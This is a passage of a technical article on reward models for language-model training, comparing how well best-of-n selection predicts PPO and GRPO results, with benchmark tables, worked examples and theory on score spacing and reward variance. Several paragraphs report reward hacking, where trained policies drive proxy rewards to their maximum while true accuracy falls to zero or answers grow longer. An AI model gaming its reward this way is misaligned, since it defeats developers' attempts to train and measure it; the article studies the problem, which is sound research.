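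As they define it, γ is calculated only from best-of-n samples, so it can't depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm or its settings, though they also suggest that it does. The results after PPO do depend on those settings, which limits what any best-of-n measure can predict.

### A forecast for mild training

Kim and colleagues don't report the Mistral policy's score before PPO. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 28.6% on the full MATH test set of 5,000 problems for a Mistral-7B model that was fine-tuned on the same MetaMATH data and chose the most probable word at each step. If the PPO runs started near that score, five of the ten reward models made the policy slightly better, five made it slightly worse, and no run changed its score by more than about 3 points.

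Best-of-64 changed the results far more than PPO did. With the Skywork process reward model, best-of-64 solved 56.2% of the problems, while PPO produced a policy that solved 29.4%. Across the ten reward models, best-of-64 results span 30 points, compared with 4 for PPO. PPO seems to have optimized against the reward models much less than best-of-64 did, although the usual worry is that reinforcement learning optimizes harder than selection. These runs were therefore unlikely to expose faults that best-of-n had missed.

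Training settings may also matter more than the choice of reward model. Wang and colleagues used PPO to raise the same kind of policy from 28.6% to 33.0%, with their own process reward model giving a reward after every step of the solution. That final score is higher than any of the ten policies reached in Kim and colleagues' later experiment, and the gain of 4.4 points is larger than the spread between the best and worst reward models there. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differ in their test problems and training details. Kim and colleagues also did not run PPO with Wang and colleagues' reward model, although a released version of it is among the fourteen, with the seventh-best γ (0.757).

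The PPO experiments covered only mathematics. The team extended its benchmark design to programming and safety, with nine reward models, but tested it there only against best-of-16 results, not against reinforcement learning. For programming, the new design predicted best-of-16 results better than existing benchmarks did. For safety, r² was not significant, although the rank correlation was above 0.6.

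None of the ten Mistral runs ended in anything like a collapse, so the experiment can't show whether a high γ would warn of one or a low γ would rule it out. There is reason to doubt that a low γ would. The Qwen process reward model has the second-lowest γ for Mistral and the lowest for Llama, and it gave the best policy after PPO. But when Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used the same reward model with GRPO in *Reward Under Attack*, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0%.

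Their experiment used a policy with only 1.5 billion parameters, problems from a difficult competition (AIME) that it had little chance of solving, and the lowest step score as the reward for a solution instead of the geometric mean. Any of these differences could explain the different outcome. Nobody measured γ for that policy and those problems, so the outcome doesn't count as a failed prediction. But it does show that a reward model can do well in one best-of-n test and one mild PPO run and still be unsafe to optimize elsewhere.

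Other recent papers report similar failures with process reward models. In *PAPO* (2026), the score of a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on process rewards alone had fallen to 2.4% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, after 1,000 steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning against a process reward model trained on labelled steps led to reward hacking in every policy tried, even when the reward also included a check of the final answer.

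Whether this happens can depend on how training uses the step scores. The usual method credits each step with the sum of the rewards that follow it, which encourages a policy to produce high-scoring steps whether or not they help. In *Stop Summation* (2025), training collapsed almost at once under this rule. Crediting each step with the lowest of those rewards instead made training work, and it matched methods that check final answers in 30% as many training steps. γ would be the same for both runs, because it depends only on how the reward model ranks finished answers.

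## RewardBench 2: reward models that do well in best-of-n and badly in PPO

Among the mathematics reward models, those with better best-of-n results usually led to better policies after PPO. But in June 2025, Malik and colleagues reported that, of 17 reward models, the top three under best-of-n ranked between 12th and 15th after PPO. Training against those three improved the policy by 0.4 to 2.3 points, while training against nine of the others improved it by 5 to 7 points.

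### One policy, two tests

The experiments were meant to validate RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, a reward model rates four answers and gets credit if it rates the one correct answer highest, so guessing scores 25%.

RewardBench 2 tested best-of-n sampling by drawing 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven existing test sets covering mathematics, coding, trivia, reasoning and instruction following, and each test set's own scoring served as the gold reward. Across 113 reward models choosing from the same answers, the correlation between benchmark score and average best-of-16 result was 0.87. That is strong, but the benchmark is itself close to a best-of-4 test, and the correlation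 doesn't measure how the reward models do in PPO.

The team had also tried using stronger models to generate the answers. Too many of their 16 answers were correct, so it hardly mattered which one the reward model picked. A developer with a strong policy would have the same problem and need harder prompts.

The PPO study started from the same Tulu model and used 17 reward models that the team had trained itself. The training prompts came from the Tulu 3 preference data, and the KL coefficient was 0.05. Each policy's score is its average over nine tasks, and the base policy scores 54.1. For each reward model, the team reports the best checkpoint from several training settings. A policy that climbed to 60 and then collapsed would appear as a 60, so the study can't show which reward models hold up under long training.

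The table lists all 17 reward models, ordered by best-of-16 result. "Tulu" and "Skywork" in the second column are collections of preference data, with about 270,000 and 80,000 comparisons respectively.

| Built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct | Tulu + Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu + Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
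| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu + Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu RL | Tulu + Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu RL | Tulu + Skywork | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
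| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so the orders are comparable but the heights are not.

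### How far the two orders agree

The paper does not correlate best-of-n with PPO directly, but the table allows it:

| Reward models included | Number | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.13 | 74 of 135 |
| Without the three built on Llama Instruct | 14 | 0.63 | 68 of 91 |
| Built on Tulu and trained on Tulu prompts | 12 | 0.54 | 47 of 66 |
| The same, without reversed labels | 9 | 0.00 | 18 of 36 |

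Over the full set, best-of-n is barely better than chance at predicting which of two reward models will give the better policy under PPO. It ranks 61 pairs in the opposite order from PPO, and most of these (38) include at least one of the three reward models built on Llama Instruct.

An ordinary correlation would have hidden all this. It is 0.85 across all 17 reward models but only 0.18 without the one in the last row, which was trained on reversed labels and ruined the policy.

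The bottom row of the correlation table is as discouraging as the top one, but for a different reason. Nine reward models shared the policy's lineage and were trained on correctly labeled data that included the policy's training prompts. Their benchmark scores run from about 50 to 69, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Two of the nine have identical listed settings (Tulu SFT, Tulu data, the same learning rate, one epoch), and their policies still differ by 0.8 points, two-thirds of the range. The order within this group is probably mostly noise, so no test could have predicted it well. The choice among them also hardly matters to a developer, since the reward model with the worst best-of-16 result produced a policy half a point below the best.

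Something other than the reward model seems to have limited the PPO scores. A policy trained by DPO on the same preference data, without a reward model, scored 60.3. The reward models with reversed labels did score poorly in both best-of-n and the benchmark. This agrees with the mathematics results, in that the forecast works best for identifying very bad reward models.

The two reward models trained only on Skywork data have high benchmark scores, but they ranked only 12th and 14th under best-of-16, and 11th and 10th after PPO. Best-of-n was therefore a better guide to their PPO results than the benchmark was. Malik and colleagues group them with the Llama-based reward models, as doing well on the benchmark and under best-of-n but lagging in PPO, but their best-of-16 ranks in the table don't support that grouping.

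### Why the Llama-based reward models failed

The "other lineage" is closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The team used only reward models that split text into tokens exactly as the policy does, because doing otherwise is complicated to implement. That excluded their reward models built on Qwen, another family of open models, including one that scored 73.3 on the benchmark. The study's evidence for a lineage effect therefore comes from three reward models with one common ancestor.

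One Llama-based reward model was trained on the Tulu data alone, with the same learning rate and number of epochs as two Tulu-based ones. It scored higher than both in best-of-16 sampling (54.7 against 53.6 and 53.0), but the policy trained with it using PPO scored at least 3 points lower than the policies trained with the other two. The same comparison for reward models trained on the combined data gives a gap of 4.6 to 5.9 points after PPO. These gaps are several times the difference between reward models with identical settings, which is 0.8 points, or 1.3 points for the Llama-based pair.

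One possible explanation is that PPO moved the policy to answers that were unfamiliar to the reward models and that best-of-16 couldn't reach. But the Llama-based reward models were also trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes answers from Tulu SFT itself. If unfamiliarity was the problem, it came from the network they started from rather than the preference data.

RewardBench 2 found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. The test used 977 prompts, with answers from eight language models. This preference may help explain why some reward models do well in best-of-n and badly in PPO, although the paper doesn't connect it to PPO. During PPO, a Llama-based reward model might push the policy to sound like Llama. The bias has little effect in best-of-16, because every candidate answer comes from Tulu.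 A Tulu-based reward model would instead help keep the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. The measured preference was slight, though, and nobody has tested whether it grows during training.

Mismatched prompts can't explain the Llama-based failures, because those reward models had the same training prompts as the successful ones. Prompts are a better explanation for the two reward models trained only on Skywork data. But those models had seen neither the PPO prompts nor Tulu's answers to them, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) suggests that the answers matter. It trained reward models on answers to the same prompts, written either by the policy or by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then ran GRPO against each reward model. Training on the policy's own answers led to a win rate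 of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for Gemini's, and a better score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The reward model was built on Llama and the policy on Qwen, so a reward model from a different lineage can benefit from training on the policy's answers.

Badly chosen training settings could also produce such a gap. Malik and colleagues reran the Llama-based reward models with a KL coefficient of 0.0325, and the gap remained. This rules out the explanation that the KL penalty had held those policies back, but it is weaker evidence about exploitation, which a *stronger* penalty would test better. PPO's value function could also contribute to the gap. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, earlier work from the same institute, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) initialized the value function as a copy of the reward model. If Malik and colleagues did the same, each run with a Llama-based reward model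 also used a value function from the other lineage, and part of the damage may come from poor advantage estimates rather than bad reward scores. GRPO has no value function, so running it with the same reward models would help test this.

The study measures how well the policies do on tasks but gives no proxy scores for the PPO runs, which limits all these explanations. The policy that ended at 54.5, almost where it began, might have gained a lot of proxy score without improving on the tasks, which would be overoptimization. Or PPO might not have raised the proxy score much, which can happen when a reward model gives a policy's answers scores that are too similar. The results show that best-of-n failed to predict the final policy's quality, but not that it missed an exploitable reward model.

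### Does the lineage effect appear elsewhere?

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) provides a check, though it has no best-of-n results. The team ran PPO on four policies (one InternLM, one Llama and two Qwen) using several reward models, including five existing ones built on InternLM, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The final scores are averages over 20 benchmarks.

WorldPM-72B ranked first of the five reward models for every policy, and Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model always ranked second. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model is built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it ranked third both with that model as the policy and with the two Qwen policies. After adjusting for the overall quality of each reward model and the overall level of each policy, a reward model did about 0.3 points better than expected with a policy from its own family. That difference could be chance,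 and it is at most a tenth of the effect that Malik and colleagues found. Most of the mathematics reward models also came from outside the policy's family, and best-of-n still predicted their PPO results fairly well.

A reward model with a different lineage from the policy therefore doesn't necessarily fail, and the large effect may be specific to one training setup. Malik and colleagues' advice is still sensible. They recommend copying the *recipe* of a top-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy instead of downloading the finished model. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, repeats this advice in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* and adds that the benchmark's top scorers are a good choice for selecting among answers at inference time.

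The usual benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. The paper gives the 17 reward models' scores on four other sets of fixed comparisons. The three Llama-based models take the top three places on three of these sets and are among the top five on the fourth.

### An earlier sign: bigger reward models

A year earlier, Ivison and colleagues had seen PPO results level off. They trained four reward models, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, on either the 61,000 comparisons in the UltraFeedback dataset or a mixture of about 260,000 comparisons. The policy was the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2, which averaged 56.8 before PPO.

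| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0% |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0% |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5% |

The largest and smallest gains differ by 4.5 points under best-of-16, but by only 1.2 under PPO. The reward model that ranked first under best-of-n also ranked first under PPO, though mostly through its effect on grade-school mathematics. The one that ranked last under best-of-n ranked second under PPO. The rank correlation is 0.4, which means very little with only four reward models. All four came from the policy's own lineage, so the smaller spread under PPO doesn't depend on a lineage mismatch between reward model and policy.

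Part of the compression comes from the choice of tests. The best-of-16 average covers only tasks that require long answers, while the PPO average covers all eleven benchmarks, including a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge on which scores barely change with preference training. Lambert, who also worked on this study, writes in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that the larger reward model raised scores on some benchmarks but not others, "and not reliably".

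The training prompts could matter more than the reward model. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from GSM8K's training set, the policies trained against the two 70-billion-parameter reward models improved greatly on GSM8K, the best from 46% to 62%. With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, prompts from outside UltraFeedback made the results worse, which the team attributes to poor generalization. In another experiment, with a Llama 3 policy, one 70-billion-parameter reward model produced an average score of 65.8 with UltraFeedback prompts and 58.9 with a mixture that included more mathematics and code. That difference of about 7 points is nearly six times the spread across the four reward models. A best-of-n test on fixed evaluation prompts would give the same result for both runs, because they used the same reward model.

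Other studies disagree about how general the levelling off is. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, also found that better reward models and better policies stop improving the outcome of RLHF. They attribute this to reward models misjudging the policy's answers, as the reward models disagreed with human preferences 35% of the time. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters under PPO. The larger one gave better results on mathematics, science and coding tests, but the smaller one was clearly ahead on AlignBench, which tests how well answers suit human preferences.

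The most recent of these studies, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), found that larger reward models helped. Among reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, even after a correction for style. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy on competition mathematics than the smallest. Training against the 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much steadier with the largest. A ceiling in one setup may therefore reflect mild training or insensitive tests rather than a general property of PPO.

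### Six reward models on personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, allows a cleaner comparison of best-of-n and PPO than RewardBench 2 does, because the same judge scored both methods' answers to the same questions. The judge, a language model, rated from 0 to 1 how well each answer met criteria specific to the user who asked. The policy was the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and PPO had no KL penalty. Before optimization, the policy averaged 0.136.

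| Reward model | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |

Best-of-16 and PPO rank the six reward models in the same order except for one swap, between two models that scored nearly the same under best-of-16. The rank correlation is 0.94, far higher than that between any of the paper's fixed benchmarks and the same PPO results. Six reward models from only two developers is a very small sample, but two unrelated orders would agree this closely less than 1% of the time. None of the six shares the policy's lineage, and training against two of them more than doubled the policy's score.

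Best-of-n was much less informative about whether PPO would make the policy worse. Best-of-16 improved on the base policy with every reward model, and even the worst one raised the average score to 0.179. PPO lowered the average with two of the six. Some failures were also larger than the averages show. Across the 18 combinations of reward model and subject area, PPO lowered the score in seven and best-of-16 in none. After PPO with the largest Skywork model, the policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society.

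PPO scores for these six reward models covered a range more than five times as wide as their best-of-16 scores, whereas PPO scores for the nine well-matched reward models in the RewardBench 2 study were all within 1.2 points of each other. The missing KL penalty and the small policy are plausible reasons for the difference. A developer who used best-of-16 to choose among the six would have picked the right one. But they could not have told from best-of-16 that the last-placed reward model would cut the policy's score almost in half, because it only looked less helpful than the rest.

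## Same ranking, different scores: why the two methods can disagree

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the proxy scores. It picks the same answer whether the winner leads by 0.01 points or by 100. PPO also depends on the gaps between scores, because the further an answer's score exceeds the expected score, the harder an update pushes the policy toward that answer. Two reward models that rank every answer identically therefore have the same gold curve under best-of-n, but PPO can produce very different policies from them.

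### A three-answer example

Suppose the base policy has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives an ordinary answer (gold score 0.5) 90% of the time, a better one (gold score 1) 9% of the time and a bad one (gold score 0) 1% of the time. The proxy scores the better answer above the ordinary one, but wrongly scores the bad answer highest.

Best-of-4 returns the bad answer if it appears among the four draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%. It returns the better answer 30.4% of the time, so the average gold score rises from 0.54 to 0.63, and the reward model looks useful.

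For reinforcement learning, take the policy that maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. This is the exponentially tilted policy mentioned earlier,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. PPO with a KL penalty aims for this policy, though a real run may not reach it. With β = 1, the spacing of the scores decides the outcome:

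| | Ordinary | Better | Bad | KL (nats) | Average gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 | 0.54 |
| Best-of-4, any spacing | 65.6% | 30.4% | 3.9% | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Optimum, scores 0, 1, 2 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Optimum, scores 0, 1, 10 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 4.5 | 0.00 |

The last policy has also moved much further from the base policy. But the two optima still differ when we choose β separately for each, so that both match best-of-4's KL of 0.22 nats. The bad answer then has a probability of 8.7% with scores of 0, 1 and 2, and 12.8% with scores of 0, 1 and 10. In the second case the average gold score is 0.49, which is lower than without optimization.

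Closely spaced scores can also hide a fault in the reward model. With β = 1 and scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the RL optimum gives the bad answer a probability of only 1.2%, which is lower than under best-of-4.

The proxy curve of a best-of-n test does change with the spacing of the proxy scores, but it can make the more harmful reward model look safer. If the tester standardizes both scores over the base policy's answers, best-of-4 raises the gold score by 0.60 standard deviations with either reward model. It raises the proxy score by 0.80 standard deviations when the proxy scores are 0, 1 and 2, but by only 0.50 when they are 0, 1 and 10, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. The proxy–gold divergence is therefore 0.19 for the first reward model, which is milder, and −0.11 for the second, which ruins the policy.

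### Best-of-n as tilting on quantiles

Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by $nF^{n-1}$, where F is its proxy quantile. The same factor can be written as

$$n F^{\,n-1} = n\, e^{(n-1)\log F}.$$

This is exponential tilting with log F in place of the score r and β = 1/(n − 1). In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use this identity to treat best-of-n as a form of RLHF in which n sets the strength of the KL penalty.

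The logarithm of a quantile can't exceed 0, so no answer can be an outlier at the top. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while moving from the 99th to the top adds only 0.01. Sessa and colleagues note that this rewards avoiding bad answers more than finding exceptional ones. They conjecture that best-of-n is more resistant to reward hacking than standard RLHF for this reason and because quantiles don't depend on the gaps between scores. Best-of-n isn't immune, though, since some gold curves fall as n grows.

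When the policy can give the same answer more than once, the exact identity adds a correction of up to log n/(n − 1) to each score. This correction is usually negligible for long answers but large in the three-answer example. With the correction included, best-of-4 behaves like tilting with scores of −0.11, 0.41 and 0.46. The bad answer scores 0.05 higher than the better one, whether its proxy score is higher by 1 point or by 9.

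BOND trains a policy to reproduce the best-of-n distribution in a single draw. It can work in rounds, because best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 policy is best-of-4, and ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024. A best-of-n test should predict the results of this kind of training well, at least as long as the trained policy matches the best-of-n distribution.

### Why some theory finds the methods nearly equivalent

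Several papers prove that best-of-n comes close to the KL-regularized optimum. The identity shows that this requires the proxy score to rise roughly in proportion to log F over the answers that matter.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out when the match is exact for a single output without ties. It requires the share of answers scoring below s to be

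$$F(s) = e^{c(s-b)} \quad \text{for } s \le b,$$

for some ceiling b and positive constant c. Taking logarithms gives log F = c(s − b), a straight line in the score. The scores must therefore bunch up below a ceiling and thin out exponentially beneath it, with no high outliers.

Normally distributed scores don't satisfy this condition, but they come fairly close. The best of 100 answers averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at a KL divergence of 3.6 nats. Exact tilting reaches the same average at 3.1 nats.

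*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n and the KL-constrained optimum reach the same average score in the limit of long answers, if n grows exponentially with answer length. The result assumes that the model draws every token independently and that an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended it to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text. In their theorem, the KL divergence per token between the two policies goes to zero, but the total can still grow with length.

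These assumptions exclude the problem in the three-answer example. When a score is the sum of many small contributions, a fixed bonus for one feature matters less and less as the answer gets longer. But a real reward model scores the whole answer at once, and it can give a huge bonus for one mannerism.

Other results use a different objective, the *win rate*, which is the probability that the chosen answer has a higher proxy score than a random answer from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL, and *Faster WIND* (2024) cites a similar proof. The win rate depends only on how the proxy ranks the answers, so these results don't apply to the average score, which PPO maximizes.

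For mild optimization, the effect of spacing has a simple form. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that if tilting moves the policy by a small KL of d, the gain in gold score starts out as

$$\sqrt{2d}\;\sigma_{\text{gold}}\;\mathrm{corr}(\text{gold}, \text{proxy}).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, and the correlation uses the proxy scores, not their ranks. For best-of-n, log F, the log of the proxy score's quantile, replaces the proxy score. The two methods therefore differ even at the start if gold scores correlate differently with proxy scores than with log F. A policy the team trained with DPO achieved about half the gain that tilting would have produced at the same KL.

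### A perfectly accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that perfect accuracy is enough for best-of-n but not for training. Let $r_G$ be the gold reward and suppose the proxy r ranks every pair of answers as $r_G$ does. The highest-scoring of n answers under r is then also the best under $r_G$, so for any other proxy r′,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_G(\text{winner under } r)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le n} r_G(y_i)\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[r_G(\text{winner under } r')\big].$$

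Nobody can select better than this from the same n answers.

The result for training concerns *reward variance*, which is how widely the proxy's scores spread over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, learn from differences between scores. If all the likely answers score almost the same, there is little to learn from. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average gold reward by γ. The theorem gives a lower limit,

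$$t_\gamma \ge C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where C depends on γ, the network, the answer length and the KL penalty. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long.

A proxy can rank answers accurately and still have arbitrarily low variance in its scores. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, the team proves that training with a perfectly accurate proxy can take arbitrarily long, while training with one that misranks almost every pair succeeds in bounded time if that proxy scores one good answer much higher than everything else.

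For example, three equally likely answers might have gold scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. An accurate proxy scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so the best answer beats the average by 0.01. A flawed proxy scores them 0.5, 0 and 1, which puts the first two in the wrong order, but the best answer beats the average by 0.5. Best-of-n does better with the accurate proxy, but reinforcement learning initially pushes the policy toward the best answer 50 times as hard with the flawed one.

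The team warns that multiplying the accurate proxy's scores by 50 to fix the problem would also amplify the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends.

### The experiments on reward variance

The team tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of preference pairs written by the policy and pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth proxy was the gold reward with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged. They put all the reward models on the same overall scale and trained the policy with RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt.

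| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed gold reward raised gold scores much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies, even though best-of-n would have ranked it joint first with the gold reward. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner with a proxy than with the gold reward, and could fall.

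Across the six proxies, reward variance after one epoch had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the gain in proxy score and 0.71 with the gain in gold score. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the gold gain. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gold gain, at 0.83.

These correlations depend heavily on the artificial proxy, the squeezed gold reward. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers put the five trained proxies in the same order, so we can't tell from those five whether variance or accuracy matters. The squeezed gold reward does separate the two. It is good evidence that low variance can make an accurate reward model less effective, but weaker evidence about how often this happens with reward models people use.

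A second experiment used four public reward models with several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that produced the highest gold score varied with the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy score, but it was inaccurate, so gold scores did not rise to match. Variance helps predict how fast training will change the policy, but a developer also needs a measure of accuracy to know whether the change is an improvement.

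Low variance may also have contributed to the lineage effect in the RewardBench 2 study.

### Errors that help training

In April 2026, some of the same researchers went further and argued that certain scoring errors speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, start from how policy gradient changes the weight of an answer in a simplified model with unrelated answers. The push on answer y is

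$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. A common answer with a fairly good score can therefore attract probability faster than a rare, excellent one.

Suppose an excellent answer has probability 0.001 and gold score 1, a mediocre answer has probability 0.1 and gold score 0.8, and everything else scores −1. The average score is −0.82. If the proxy equals the gold reward, training initially pushes the policy toward the mediocre answer about 90 times as strongly as toward the excellent one. The policy may then stay on the mediocre answer for a long time. A proxy that also scores the mediocre answer −1 prevents this, and Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough.

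The same error would greatly lower the gold score from best-of-n. In this example, best-of-16 averages 0.48 with accurate scores but −0.79 when the mediocre answer is scored −1, because it then usually has to choose at random among the answers tied at the bottom. A tester relying on best-of-n would therefore reject a proxy that could train the better policy.

Other errors are harmless in training, at least for a while. The team proves that wrong scores on answers the base policy rarely gives hardly affect the result, although this protection weakens quickly as training goes on. In the first example, the initial push on the bad answer is 0.019 with scores of 0, 1 and 2, and 0.098 with scores of 0, 1 and 10. The wider spacing partly offsets the answer's rarity, so the error matters sooner.

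The team used these ideas to adjust the usual accuracy score. Their version ignores a misranked pair if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since training would make that answer less likely anyway. They trained four language models with RLOO against 13 reward models and compared each accuracy score with the gain in gold reward. The adjusted version usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. They did not test best-of-n as a predictor, so the weak correlations are direct evidence only against accuracy scores.

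### What GRPO's normalization removes

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's scores. As Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out, this makes the advantages independent of the reward model's zero point and scale. Uneven spacing survives the division. For groups of three answers:

| Proxy scores | GRPO advantages | Rank-based advantages |
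|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −2, 0, 2 |
| 0, 10, 20 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −2, 0, 2 |
| 0, 1, 10 | −0.82, −0.59, 1.41 | −2, 0, 2 |

In the last row, the outlier raises the group's average so much that GRPO makes the middle answer less likely.

GRPO limits how much an outlier can count. In a group of G answers, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 2.65 for a group of eight, however high the top score is. In groups of two, every advantage is 1 or −1 unless the scores tie, so only their order matters. In very large groups, the advantage approaches the score's distance from the average in standard deviations, so the gaps between scores count in full.

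An experiment without this limit suggests that it matters. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with RLOO and checked a random share of answers, replacing the proxy score with the gold score and subtracting a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer. They varied how often they checked answers but kept the average penalty the same. Rare, large penalties produced advantages as low as −28.7, compared with −7.5 for frequent, small ones. With GRPO's division and the same groups of eight, no advantage could have gone below −2.65. The policy trained with rare penalties beat the base policy in 67.2% of comparisons, against 71.4% for the one trained with frequent penalties. The team attributes part of this difference to a few extreme advantages dominating the updates. Frequent checks also put more gold reward into training, which probably explains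 some of the difference.

The division should also reduce the problem of low reward variance, since shrinking all of a prompt's scores by the same factor leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. But it magnifies meaningless differences in score when a reward model rates all the answers to a prompt almost equally.

It also gives extra weight to rare successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that if correct answers score 1, incorrect answers score 0, and a share p of answers are correct, each correct answer in a large group gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This advantage is 1 when half the answers are correct and about 10 when 1% are. A rare bad answer that a faulty checker marks as correct would get the same extra weight.

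GRPO's usual KL penalty also weakens the link with tilting. Vojnovic and Yun show that once training settles, the penalty acts like KL measured in the opposite direction. Without clipping, the settled policy multiplies an answer's base probability by 1/(1 − A/β), where A is its average advantage, whereas tilting would multiply it by a constant times $e^{A/\beta}$. The two factors are similar when A is small compared with β. But β is often small (the default in one popular software library is 0.04), so the factors can differ greatly.

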